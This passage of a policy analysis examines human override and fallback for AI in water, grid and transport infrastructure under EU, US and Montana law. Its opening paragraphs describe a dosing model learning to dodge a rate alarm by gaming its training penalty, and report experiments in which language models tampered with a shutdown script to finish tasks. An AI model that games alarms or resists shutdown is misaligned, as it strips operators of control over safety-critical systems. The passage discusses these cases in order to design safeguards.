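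None of the rules directly addresses an AI system that works around the restrictions people place on it. "Unexpected performance" is broad enough to include this, but a stop button is useful only if the system obeys it. The Act's preamble comes closest, calling where appropriate for a system that responds to the human operator and has the built-in constraints mentioned earlier. Another recital mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent, but it concerns general-purpose AI models, and the related binding duties fall on the models' developers. NERC's operating standards assign authority regardless of what caused the problem, and its security standards are mainly meant to keep out unauthorized people.

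A system can work around a restriction without anything like an intention to do so. For example, an alarm might sound whenever the chlorine dose rises by more than 0.5 milligrams per litre in an hour. If engineers penalised the model during training each time it set off the alarm, the model could learn to raise the dose by 0.4 milligrams per litre an hour. In five hours, the dose would double from 2 to 4 milligrams per litre without an alarm. An independent chlorine monitor with a fixed upper limit would catch this because it responds to the level of chlorine, not to how fast the dose changes.

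An AI agent that can run commands on a company's network could interfere with an override in ways that a conventional dosing model, which produces only a number, cannot. In experiments that Palisade Research published in 2025, some language models tampered with a script meant to shut them down, so that they could finish their task. The test setting was artificial, but utilities are starting to use AI agents, and the precautions are easy to take. The agent's account should have no permission to change alarm limits, override settings or its own access rights, and at least one way of disconnecting the agent should be off the network.

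### Enough time to act

An override prevents harm only if the operator completes every step before the process becomes dangerous:

*time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time before harm*

The clock starts when the AI system's output goes wrong, which may be long before anyone notices. "Time to act" runs until the equipment has responded, so it includes the drive to a pumping station or the minutes a power station takes to reduce its output. The following figures are hypothetical but realistic:

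| Process | Detect | Diagnose | Decide | Act | Total | Time before harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reservoir that is no longer filling | 2.4 hours | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 hour | About 4.2 hours | 9.6 hours |
| Overloaded power line | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Falling grid frequency | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

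In the first case, an AI system has wrongly switched off the pumps that fill a town's reservoir. The town uses 10 million litres a day, or about 417,000 litres an hour, so the 4 million litres left before the pressure drops too far will last 9.6 hours. An alarm sounds after the first million litres, and a technician drives out and starts the pumps with more than five hours to spare. If the alarm is broken and the operator next checks the level at the end of an eight-hour shift, the other steps bring the total to 9.75 hours, which is slightly too late. For a reservoir, a second level sensor with its own alarm is therefore more useful than a faster way to start the pumps.

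When a power line is overloaded, most of the override time can go on reducing the load. If an AI dispatch tool puts 60 megawatts too much on a line, and each megawatt that a nearby power station cuts takes half a megawatt off that line, the station has to cut 120 megawatts. At 10 megawatts a minute this takes 12 minutes, plus one for the phone call. With the other steps, the override takes 20 minutes. The line can carry the excess for only 15, so the override fails even though the operator made no mistake.

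If two such stations cut their output together, the total falls to 14 minutes. Disconnecting customers at the far end of the line might take only one minute after she decides, for a total of eight. EOP-011's requirement for manual load shedding was not written with AI in mind, but it matters for AI because it gives the operator an action that is fast enough when less disruptive ones are too slow.

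NERC also sets time limits. Exceeding some operating limits could spread trouble across a whole interconnected grid. Each of these limits has a maximum time for which a transmission company may exceed it, and the glossary caps that time at 30 minutes. The company must also ensure that grid conditions are assessed at least every 30 minutes. In the example, an overload that began just after one assessment could do its damage before the next, so the operator depends on continuous monitoring to detect it in time.

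Human override is too slow to stop a sudden fall in grid frequency. A North American grid runs at 60 hertz, and its frequency falls when generation is less than demand. The initial rate of fall is roughly the missing share of power, multiplied by 60 and divided by twice the grid's inertia constant. That constant is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full output. With 2% of the power missing and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.02 × 60 ÷ 8, or 0.15 hertz a second. At that rate, relays set to start disconnecting customers at 59.5 hertz would do so after 3.3 seconds. Power stations would slow the fall by raising their output, but they also do this automatically. People can therefore shape the response only in advance, when engineers choose the settings.

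Article 14 sets no time condition, so a provider could supply a stop button that works only after the harm has happened. EOP-011 does better by tying the speed of manual load shedding to the emergency it is meant to relieve. A regulator could do the same for AI by requiring suppliers to state how quickly each type of error becomes dangerous, and deployers to show that their slowest shift can act within that time.

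### When pressing stop causes the outage

A stop button can cause a power cut even when it works. Suppose the AI battery controller described earlier now runs 20 batteries of 20 megawatts each, on a grid with 20,000 megawatts of running capacity. On a still evening, all the batteries are discharging at full power. An operator suspects a fault and presses stop, and the batteries drop to zero. The grid loses 400 megawatts, or 2% of its power, and about three seconds later the relays may start disconnecting customers. A grid can't safely stop the way a road vehicle often can, because it has to keep supply equal to demand every second.

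When an AI system halts, Article 14(4)(e) requires it to do so "in a safe state". The better reading of this phrase includes the equipment that the AI system controls, because paragraph 2 makes preventing risks to health and safety the aim of oversight. Read literally, the phrase covers only the AI system, which does nothing once it is off. Overseers must be able to intervene in the system *or* interrupt it, so a supplier whose controller cannot stop safely all at once could let the operator limit its output or bring it down gradually.

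A gentler stop could work in several ways. The batteries could hold their last output, which would help briefly but soon stop matching demand as the wind changes. They could reduce their output by 40 megawatts a minute for ten minutes while other power stations take over. Or each battery could switch to a conventional controller that responds to the frequency it measures, which is already a form of fallback operation.

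Different faults call for different kinds of stop. If the AI system is making the batteries swing rapidly between charging and discharging, letting that continue for ten more minutes could be worse than losing the batteries. Designers of industrial machinery handle a similar choice by distinguishing a stop that cuts the power immediately from one that brings the machine to rest before cutting it. A battery operator probably needs both, and needs to know in advance which to use for which symptoms.

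Operators are also reluctant to stop a system when stopping it is disruptive, and they can be right to hold back even when they have the authority, the channel and the time to act. If an undetected fault would do five times as much damage as the outage from pressing stop, the operator should press it only when she thinks the chance of a real fault is above 20%. If the two would do equal damage, she should press it only when she is certain there is a fault. With a smooth handover, she could stop the system on a slight suspicion and investigate afterwards.

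A grid can probably depend on a single AI system if its operators hold enough reserve to cover the loss of everything the system controls. They already hold enough to survive the sudden loss of their largest power station. A planner who counted the 20 batteries separately would put the largest possible loss at 20 megawatts, but one system controls them all, so the right figure is 400 megawatts. If the grid held that much reserve, the operator could press the button without cutting anyone off.

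### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Few lawmakers have tried to impose an override duty on companies that use AI in infrastructure. The Montana Legislature came close with its *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced as Senate Bill 212. The bill's main purpose was to limit the state's power to restrict the private ownership and use of computers, software and other computational resources, but it also contained a section on critical infrastructure that an AI system controls "in whole or in part".

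Under that section, the deployer would have had to ensure that it could disable the AI system's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", and to consider the disruption to the infrastructure when carrying out a full shutdown. It would also have had to adopt a risk management policy, test it, and review it every year. The policy would have needed a fallback mechanism and a redundancy and mitigation plan so that the deployer could keep operating the facility without the AI system.

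The Montana Legislature then struck out all three duties and replaced them with a much weaker one. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an analysis from a firm that follows state legislation, reports that the governor signed the amended bill on 16 April 2025. The section changed as follows:

| | As introduced | As enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to disable the AI system and return to human control | Required, within a reasonable time | Not required |
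| Disruption from a shutdown | Deployer must consider it | Not mentioned |
| Risk management policy | Deployer must adopt it, test it and review it yearly | Deployer must develop it after deploying the system |
| Content of the policy | Fallback mechanism, redundancy and mitigation plan | "Reasonable", and takes account of a recognised AI risk framework |
| AI systems covered | Any machine learning system that controls a critical facility | Only those that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |

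The duty that remains in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) is two sentences long. It sets no deadline for the policy, and the deployer develops the policy after deploying the system, so a water company could run an AI controller for some time without one. The company does not have to test the policy, follow it or send it to anyone. A plan it has already prepared under federal requirements satisfies the duty.

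The frameworks that deployers must consider could still lead them to include an override. One of these, the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends mechanisms to deactivate AI systems that do not perform as intended. But a company that considered this recommendation and rejected it would arguably have complied, as long as its policy was reasonable overall.

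The law also covers fewer AI systems than the bill did. MultiState points out that the law never defines a consequential decision, although the facilities fall into 22 broad categories that include power plants and water systems. The Montana Legislature excluded systems for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, in wording similar to Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. It also excluded technology that communicates in natural language to give information or recommendations, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. An AI assistant that advises grid operators in natural language during an emergency could therefore be exempt.

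The legislature had reasonable grounds for changing the original bill. The bill required "human control", but equipment that acts within seconds has to fall back on conventional automation. A utility could not know what a court would consider a "reasonable amount of time", and some companies would have had to write one plan for Montana and another for federal regulators. The legislature could have solved these problems by allowing a return to conventional controls, setting the time limit according to the process being controlled, and accepting federal plans that included an override. The flexible time limit was arguably a strength anyway, because a response time that is reasonable for a reservoir is far too slow for an overloaded power line.

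Another change to the act may matter more in the long run. The act allows the state, counties and cities to restrict lawful uses of computational resources in ways that infringe on rights to property and free expression only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. MultiState compares this to strict scrutiny, the hardest test US courts apply to a law. The introduced bill's list of compelling interests included ensuring that operators could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. The legislature replaced that item with ensuring that such a facility develops a risk management policy, and kept the others.

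The list is not exhaustive, so a court could still accept a working override as a compelling interest. The act also does not affect federal rules such as the NERC standards, but most water systems have no equivalent of those standards. Although the act was originally meant to require a manual override, a Montana city that made one a condition of a private water company's permit might now have to defend that condition in court under the act.

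## Fallback: running the service without the AI system

Once an operator takes control from an AI system, conventional automation, remote manual control or hand operation on site has to take over. The binding rules on keeping infrastructure running mostly predate AI. They require companies to prepare for losing a building, a communications link or the power supply, but it is much less clear whether they also require preparation for losing an AI system.

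### Conventional automation, remote control and hand operation

Each level of fallback depends on different things being in place beforehand, as chlorine dosing at the waterworks shows:

| | Conventional automation | Remote manual control | Hand operation on site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What sets the dose | The PLC, by a fixed rule | An operator at a control room screen | A technician at the pump |
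| Equipment | A controller with its own program and its own path to the pump | Working SCADA and a pump that accepts remote settings | A local switch, dial or hand wheel |
| Information | Settings that suit present conditions | Live readings and a way to work out the right dose | Gauges or a test kit, and a dosing chart |
| Communications | None beyond the site | A link between the control room and the site | A phone or radio |
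| People | Engineers who keep the settings current | Enough operators for all the sites at once | Trained crews who can reach each site |

Conventional automation is usually the best fallback because it needs no extra staff on shift and reacts as fast as the process does. For a battery controller that acts every four seconds, it is the only fallback that would work. However, the settings of conventional automation can go out of date unnoticed. Suppose a water company's engineers set the PLC's fallback chemical dose to 2 milligrams per litre, and a year later the company moves its intake to a part of the river where the water needs 2.6. The AI system raises the dose within the hour, so customers still get safe water and nobody has a reason to check the PLC's setting. When the AI system fails, the pump drops to the old dose, which is now 23% too low.

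Remote manual control takes attention, which limits how many sites one operator can run. An operator who needs two minutes to check and adjust each site, and has to return to it every half hour, can run 15 sites. A company with 120 sites would need eight such operators on every shift, although one person might have been enough to watch the AI system.

Grid operators may lose the information they need while they can still control the equipment. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic et al., 2021) lists 14 kinds of systems and facilities that control room staff depend on. One is the state estimator, which calculates load and generation across the grid and fills in for failed meters. Another shows what would happen if a line or power station were lost. Losing a tool like these can leave staff unable to do certain tasks, even though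 every circuit breaker still responds to their commands. The paper also lists what a new tool needs before control room staff will accept it, including a way to take manual control when it malfunctions. For a forecasting tool, staff would need another forecast to use instead.

Hand operation needs no network, so it can still work when the control room has lost contact with a site. But the equipment has to allow it. A company that saves money by ordering pumps without local controls cannot use this fallback for as long as it keeps those pumps.

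### The fallback clauses in the multinational guidance

CISA and its partner agencies advise on fallback in four sections of their December 2025 guidance. The broadest clause is in section 2.4, where CISA tells operators to ensure that failsafe mechanisms "revert to traditional automation or manual" for any process that uses AI. The clause covers both advisory and closed-loop systems, with no exception for small utilities. It lets operators choose the fallback, which is sensible because a reservoir and a battery need different ones.

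In Section 3.4, the agencies advise setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI system's output falls below performance and safety limits. This is easy for a demand forecast, because actual demand is known within the hour. It is much harder for a model that predicts which transformers will fail, because it may take years to show that the model has become worse.

Even for a forecast, a fixed error threshold can trigger the fallback at the wrong time. Suppose the AI forecast is normally wrong by 1.2% on average and the older statistical forecast by 2%, and the operator switches back to the older one whenever the AI forecast's average error over six hours exceeds 2%. In a storm, the AI forecast might be wrong by 4% and the older one by 7%, so switching would make things worse. It is more useful to compare the two methods over the same hours, which requires keeping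 the older forecast running. This costs some money, but it also keeps the fallback in working order.

In section 4.2, the agencies ask operators to add the AI system's new failure states to their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the system. The dosing controller has at least four such states, and they call for different procedures:

- If it sends nothing, the PLC can detect the silence and switch to its own rule.
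- If it keeps repeating its last value, the PLC has to check whether the value changes when the flow and water quality do.
- If it sends a plausible but wrong dose, only an independent chlorine monitor or a person will reveal the problem.
- If the vendor withdraws the service, the works may have weeks of notice but must then manage without the AI system permanently.

In section 2.3, on dealing with vendors, the agencies advise operators to specify the conditions under which AI features can be turned off, with the operator in control, and to ask whether the product can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud. A utility has to settle this before it buys. If the AI feature and the basic control program are sold as one piece of software, turning off the first may turn off the second, and a small utility will find it hard to get the vendor to separate them after the purchase.

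None of the four clauses specifies how much service the fallback must provide or for how long. A waterworks that could dose by hand for only one hour, at half its normal output, would have a "manual" mode to revert to under section 2.4. The agencies could hardly have set the same figures for every sector, but they could have advised each operator to set its own and write them down.

### What Article 15(4) of the AI Act leaves optional

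The EU AI Act is binding, but it is weaker than the voluntary guidance on this point. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under the same provision, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A provider can therefore achieve robustness in another way, or use redundancy without a backup plan.

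The article is also about keeping the AI system working, whereas section 2.4 of the guidance is about keeping the process running when that system fails. A supplier could install a second server with an identical copy of the dosing model and accurately describe this as technical redundancy. The second server would help if the first one overheated, but not if the model had learned the wrong response to muddy water.

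The wording is permissive because Article 15 covers every high-risk system, including software that sorts job applications, and a compulsory backup would make little sense for many of them. Another reason is that the duty falls on the provider, who can't train a waterworks' staff or keep a dosing chart on site. But Article 26 does not require the deployer to have a backup either.

### Backup control centres and restarting a dead grid

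Grid operators have had firmer fallback duties for years. Under NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, the standard known as EOP-008-2, companies that run or oversee the North American bulk power system must have a plan for continuing to do so when their main control centre can no longer do its job. The main requirements are specific:

- The backup must provide monitoring, control, logging and alarms good enough for the company to keep complying with all the reliability standards.
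- The company must be able to move fully to the backup within two hours.
- The main and backup functions must not depend on each other.
- The company must test the plan every year, run the backup for at least two continuous hours and record how long the move took.

Reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a wide area, must have a complete backup centre. Transmission companies and balancing authorities may instead contract out the backup functions, as long as certified operators staff them. The standard does not require a third centre, so a company that loses its main centre can operate from its backup alone without breaking the rule. If it expects to be without one of the two for more than six months, it must submit a plan for restoring that centre.

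The second standard, EOP-005-3, covers restoring the grid after a blackout. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so restoration has to begin with a few that do not, such as some hydroelectric plants. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* requires each transmission company to have a plan for using these "blackstart" stations to energise a path to larger ones, and then to reconnect customers in amounts that the small, fragile network can handle. The company must check at least every five years, by simulation, testing or analysis of real events, that the plan would work. Each blackstart station must be tested at least once every three calendar years.

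That test is a good model for AI fallback because it removes the support the company is preparing to do without. The company has to start the station without help from the grid, or show that the station can keep running when cut off from it. A manufacturer's certificate is not enough. However, the test does not require the company to cut the station's internet connection. If the start-up sequence had come to rely on a cloud AI service, the station could pass the test and then fail in a blackout that also took down the telephone network.

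The EU has similar rules with different figures. Under Article 42 of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196*, each transmission company must have a backup control room in a different place, with at least its critical tools, and must be able to transfer its work there within three hours. The backup room, the critical tools and the substations needed for restoration must keep working for at least 24 hours without their main power supply, although the minimum may be shorter for substations in Ireland and the Baltic region served by Latvia's grid. Article 41 requires a voice communication system that can also run for at least 24 hours without its main power supply, so that people can coordinate the grid's restoration.

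The regulation also covers the loss of software, at least in the electricity market. Under Article 35 of the same code (European Commission, 2017), a transmission company may suspend some market activities if the tools it needs to facilitate them are unavailable. Direct instruction then replaces the market software, and power stations and other large users must, where technically possible, operate at the output the company sets.

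A company with the legal power to give those instructions may not have time to give them. If 150 power stations each needed a two-minute phone call, three operators doing nothing else would take 100 minutes to call them all. Wind and demand could change considerably in that time. The company could call only the 30 largest stations and leave the rest at their last output, but it would need to identify those 30 beforehand.

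### Wider duties on critical entities and water systems

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers sectors beyond the grid, including water, heating, gas and transport. Article 13 requires critical entities to take suitable measures to prevent and resist incidents, limit their effects and recover from them, taking business continuity into account. They must describe these measures in a resilience plan. The directive defines an incident as an event that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so, which is broad enough to include the failure of an AI system. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, and the duties start ten months after each operator receives its notice, so many operators will first have to comply in 2027.

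The directive is narrower than it first appears because it leaves cybersecurity to a companion law, NIS2, which requires measures such as backups, disaster recovery and crisis management for network and information systems. A hacked dosing controller would clearly come under NIS2. A controller that learned the wrong dose is harder to place, because nobody has attacked it and its data may be intact. An operator could reasonably cover this failure in its plan for either law, but a careless operator could omit it from both.

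US water law has a clearer gap. Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act, which Congress rewrote in 2018, requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including the resilience of their automated systems, and to prepare an emergency response plan within six months of the assessment. They must review both every five years, and the smallest covered systems have until the end of December 2026 to certify their latest plans. The plan must include procedures and equipment for responding to "a malevolent act or natural hazard" that threatens the supply of safe water.

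A waterworks could prepare thoroughly for cyberattacks and floods, satisfy the law, and still have no procedure for an AI system's own mistake, such as a retrained model that starts underdosing. In practice, a good plan for a cyberattack would help, since staff who can dose by hand after an attack can also do it after a software fault. But if the procedure begins with "upon confirmation of a cyberattack", staff might not know that it applies, which could delay them by several hours.

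### When the main and backup centres run the same AI

Suppose a transmission company has an AI dispatch tool in its control centre and a second copy in a backup centre 50 kilometres away, with separate servers, power supplies and data links. The vendor installs a retrained model at both sites. The next day, the weather is unlike anything in the training data, and the tool recommends schedules that would overload several lines. The operators distrust it and take 90 minutes to move to the backup centre, where the second copy recommends the same schedules because it runs the same model.

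The company may still have complied with EOP-008. The two copies were independent in that either could have run if the other had burned down. The move took less than two hours, and the last annual test went well because the tool was working properly that day. The standard even makes this arrangement more likely, because it requires a process for keeping the backup consistent with the main centre, and installing identical software is the simplest way to do that.

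A second copy of the tool at a backup centre protects the company only from faults that are local to one centre. If the tool is unusable for 20 hours a year, 5 because of dead servers or broken links and 15 because of problems with the model or its data, the backup centre helps only with the 5. Spending more on securing the backup centre would not reduce the other 15.

Defenders of the existing rules can reply that the rules already cover this case. EOP-008 applies to the loss of a control centre's "functionality", which can happen without losing the building. The backup must let the company comply with every other reliability standard, including the duty to act to keep its area reliable, and a centre whose only dispatch tool gives dangerous advice does not meet that requirement. EU law is more explicit. A separate regulation on operating the transmission system, 2017/1485, requires each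 transmission company to have a business continuity plan for losing its critical tools and to review it every year. On this view, a special rule for AI would add paperwork and might soon be out of date, while a duty to maintain a function applies to whatever software performs it.

This reply seems right as a reading of the law, but it is less reassuring in practice, because the company can pass every check that EOP-008 prescribes without learning whether it can manage without the tool. The annual test simulates the loss of the main centre and leaves the AI running at the backup. The company would discover the breach only when the tool failed at both centres, when the finding would be of little use to customers. The later discussion of drills and audits covers how to test for this properly.

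Conventional software can also fail at both sites at once, though AI makes the problem worse in one respect. Control centres have long run the same conventional software at both sites, and a bad update could disable both. Something similar happened before the 2003 blackout in North America, when one company's backup server took over a stalled alarm program from the main server and failed too. Operators can see that a conventional program has crashed, but a learned model that meets unfamiliar conditions may keep producing plausible numbers at both sites without any warning.

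The argument also has limited force today, because most of the AI that grid operators have described is advisory and operators still run conventional tools alongside it. If they lose an AI forecast, they can usually use a conventional one. The argument will matter much more once companies retire the conventional tools, as Britain's system operator plans to do.

To reduce the risk cheaply, companies could install a new model at the main centre first and leave the previous version at the backup for a month. Better still, they could keep a conventional dispatch program at the backup. Neither should breach EOP-008, which requires the two centres to have consistent functions but not identical software. The older version would probably share some of the new model's weaknesses, so staggering updates protects mainly against a bad update. The conventional program would probably produce less efficient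 schedules, but it would make different mistakes from the model.

### Three months without outside connections

Cyber security agencies have recently begun to ask operators to run independently for much longer than two or 24 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and every other network for three months while still delivering critical services. It also recommends being able to rebuild those systems completely from offline backups that operators know to be good.

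The United States followed in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA wants operators to plan for isolated operation "for weeks to months" and to practise switching to manual control. CISA also wants them to assume that telecommunications, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable in a conflict, and that attackers will already have some access to their control networks. It had begun piloting assessments at individual operators but was short of regional staff to carry them out.

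In July 2026 the agencies added a technical guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), which covers the steps from listing vital systems to testing an isolation plan. The guide is voluntary, and its many "must" statements describe best practice. The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless sees an emerging expectation that operators be able to maintain essential services while disconnected or partly compromised (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026).

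Attackers are the reason for all this advice, but isolation is also a severe test of AI fallback. The July guide illustrates a gradual plan with a fictional transmission company, which closes its connections in five steps:

1. Staff who work remotely lose access to the control systems.
2. Staff on the premises lose remote access too.
3. The company cuts all links between its control systems and its other networks.
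4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

An AI system in a vendor's cloud would stop contributing by step 3 of the plan. The company would then be in fallback operation even if nothing was wrong with the AI system. An operator that completed the plan and still met its service target would have shown that it did not need cloud AI to meet that target.

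A model on a server inside the control network would keep running during isolation, but its advice could get steadily worse. It would no longer receive weather forecasts, and by step 5 it would have lost data from neighbouring grids. The vendor could not retrain it as the seasons changed over three months. One-way links called data diodes can let some data in or out during isolation, so a company might be able to keep receiving weather forecasts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed diode can itself disrupt operations.

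Local systems can also have dependencies that staff have forgotten. The guide notes that control systems often get shared login services, time signals, storage and security certificates from the office network. If the operators' screens check passwords against an office server, cutting the link could lock out the people who are supposed to take over by hand. The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one at a time may miss such connections. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice from the US water sector's threat-sharing organisation, encourages utilities to keep a paper copy of the plan, which staff could still read if isolation made the file server unreachable.

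If an attacker has already altered the model, isolation is not enough and the operator has to rebuild. It may be hard to tell which saved version of the model is clean if someone has been feeding it false data for months. The Australian agency accepts that the minimum state for restarting a service may differ greatly from normal and may involve manual processes. The safest choice would often be to rebuild the conventional controls first and add the AI system later, but this is possible only if the company has kept a working copy of the conventional program.

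The July guide also asks operators to identify their critical customers, such as hospitals' suppliers or military bases, and to set a target for serving them, in megawatts or in millions of gallons of water a day. This target and the three-month period supply the two figures missing from the AI guidance, a level of service and a length of time. An operator could combine the two documents to set a standard such as delivering 60% of normal output for 90 days with every AI system off.

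The effect of running at 60% of normal supply depends on the sector. CISA's acting director told reporters that an electricity company can choose which customers to supply, but water systems are not designed to work that way. A grid operator with 60% of its normal power can keep a hospital fully supplied and rotate cuts among other customers, while a waterworks with 60% of its normal water mostly has to persuade the whole town to use less before the pressure falls.

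### Staffing 120 sites with 90 people

During isolation, staff will most likely have to do by hand any work that automated systems used to do across the boundary. The Australian Signals Directorate names staffing levels as one reason operators may struggle to isolate completely.

A water company with 120 unattended pumping and treatment sites would have to staff every site around the clock if its AI system and conventional automation were both out of use. With three shifts a day and two people per shift, for safety around chlorine and electrical equipment, each site would need six person-shifts a day, or 720 across all sites. If the company had 90 trained staff, each working one shift a day, it could cover 15 of the 120 sites.

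Changing the shift pattern helps less than one might hope:

| Arrangement | Person-shifts per site each day | Sites that 90 staff can cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people, three 8-hour shifts, no days off | 6 | 15 |
| The same, with two days off a week | 6 | 10 |
| Two people, two 12-hour shifts, no days off | 4 | 22 |
| One person, three 8-hour shifts, no days off | 3 | 30 |

Staff might keep up the 12-hour pattern for a week before they became too tired to work safely. Over three months they would need days off, so the company could realistically staff only 10 sites, and fewer after allowing for illness. If the 10 largest sites delivered 60% of the water, the company could meet a 60% target by staffing those and closing the rest. If all its sites were about the same size, the same people could deliver only about 8%.

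Companies often plan to borrow staff from their neighbours, which works well after a local flood but badly if the neighbours use the same vendor's AI system and have lost it on the same day. The July guide warns that companies also compete for vendors, repair contractors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. A plan that counts on 50 borrowed technicians should therefore name the companies that would supply them and the control software those companies use.

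If each site can run for a while on conventional automation, crews only need to visit to check the water and adjust the settings, and nobody has to stay. Suppose a visit takes a pair of technicians one hour, including the drive. Ninety people in three eight-hour shifts make 15 pairs per shift, and each pair can make eight visits, so they can reach all 120 sites every eight hours. If everyone has two days off a week, there are enough people for 10 pairs per shift, and each site gets a visit every 12 hours.

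This is safe only if the PLC at each site can hold an acceptable dose for 12 hours without correction, even in bad weather. That is demanding, but engineers can check each site, and the company can send crews more often to those that fail. If a company deletes the conventional programs to save on maintenance, the job will need roughly 1,000 people, allowing for days off, instead of the 90 staff who can just about do it with those programs.

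## Transport: stopping safely and running a reduced service

Staff who take over a grid or a waterworks from an AI system have to keep it running while they do so. In transport, stopping the vehicle is usually an easier option. A stationary car or train can't run into anything, so a standstill is its safe state. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, so if a twin-engined airliner loses an engine over the ocean, the crew has to fly on with the other one to an airport.

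When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it should reach what developers call a *minimal risk condition*. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles define this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. How much it reduces the risk depends on where the car stops. An approaching driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs about 25 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour, but about 105 metres from 105 kilometres an hour. A car stopped in a traffic lane is therefore much more dangerous on a motorway than on a city street, and it may be worth driving a little further with a faulty system to reach the hard shoulder.

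In a *degraded mode*, a service keeps running with reduced capability. Suppose a metro line runs 30 automatic trains an hour with 1,000 passengers on each. If the control system fails, the trains stop, which keeps passengers safe but halts the service. If drivers can then move the trains slowly by sight, with longer gaps between them, the line might run 10 trains an hour and carry 10,000 passengers instead of the usual 30,000.

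The difference between stopping safely and running a reduced service matters most when many vehicles stop together. One driverless car waiting at the kerb inconveniences its passenger, but a hundred stopped in junctions can block buses and ambulances, even if every car has worked as designed.

### How EU law divides transport

The EU AI Act treats AI that manages road traffic differently from AI in vehicles. Traffic management AI, such as a system that adjusts traffic lights, falls under Annex III. If it is high-risk, the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 will apply to it directly. Cars, trains, unmanned aircraft and marine equipment come under the product laws listed in Section B of Annex I (*Annex I*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), and Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

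The 2026 amendment keeps this division. Under the new Article 2(2), AI in Section B products is subject only to the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing, and the Act's final provisions. Under those final provisions, when the Commission writes sector rules on AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" (*CHAPTER XIII*, law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provisions). The European Union brought these instructions into effect on 27 July 2026 and also extended them to seven more articles of aviation law, on subjects such as flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers.

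| Transport AI | Place in the AI Act | Where an oversight duty would come from | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road traffic management | Annex III | Articles 14 and 26 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Cars and lorries | Annex I, Section B | Vehicle approval rules | Future rules must take Article 14 into account; the amendment sets no deadline |
| Trains | Annex I, Section B | Rail interoperability rules | As for cars |
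| Marine equipment | Annex I, Section B | Marine equipment rules | As for cars |
| Aviation | Annex I, Section B for unmanned aircraft; Article 108 more widely | Aviation safety rules | First proposal published in November 2025 |

The instruction to the Commission has two weaknesses. The Commission has to take Article 14 into account but doesn't have to adopt it, so it could still write a weaker requirement. The instruction also refers only to the part of the Act that contains Article 14, which leaves out Article 26. A future rule for driverless taxis could therefore require a car that people can supervise without requiring the taxi company to employ enough people to supervise it. This gap matters most on the road, because aviation and rail laws already regulate operators closely.

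The definition of a safety component is also hard to apply to a fleet that stops safely but blocks the streets. In its draft guidelines on Annex I products, the European Commission treats an AI system that triggers a "safe stop" in dangerous conditions as having a safety function. It also excludes "minor service degradation" from the harms that count, and assesses danger in the context of the product. A supplier that examined one car at a time might find each stop harmless and overlook that 100 stopped cars could block a fire engine's route.

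### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to turn the AI Act's requirements into aviation rules, but its two proposals are only steps towards binding law. It published the first, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that the second, due in 2026, would build this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

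In September 2026 the agency described its approach to regulators from Asia and the Pacific. EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels according to the role it leaves to people:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions.
- Level 1 assists a person, for example by analysing information for a pilot.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with limited or no human intervention in real time.

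Level 1 roughly matches advisory AI, and levels 2 and 3 match closed-loop AI. EASA says the June 2026 draft is the first issue of its technical guidance to explore level 3.

EASA expects "a clear and workable human role", which includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough. It suggests authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For an aircraft, recovery is the most important part of that role. If an AI system hands control to a pilot during a steep turn in cloud, the pilot has the override but must still work out what the aircraft is doing and level the wings.

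The agency also says that some AI tools used by aviation companies may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This is reasonable when an engineer recalculates the result by another method. Extending the exemption to cases where someone merely approves the output would be a mistake, because people in the experiments often accepted wrong advice.

### Ships

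The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has the most detailed fallback rules of the three. Its voluntary code for autonomous ships (*Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session*, 2026) took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard (2026). gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

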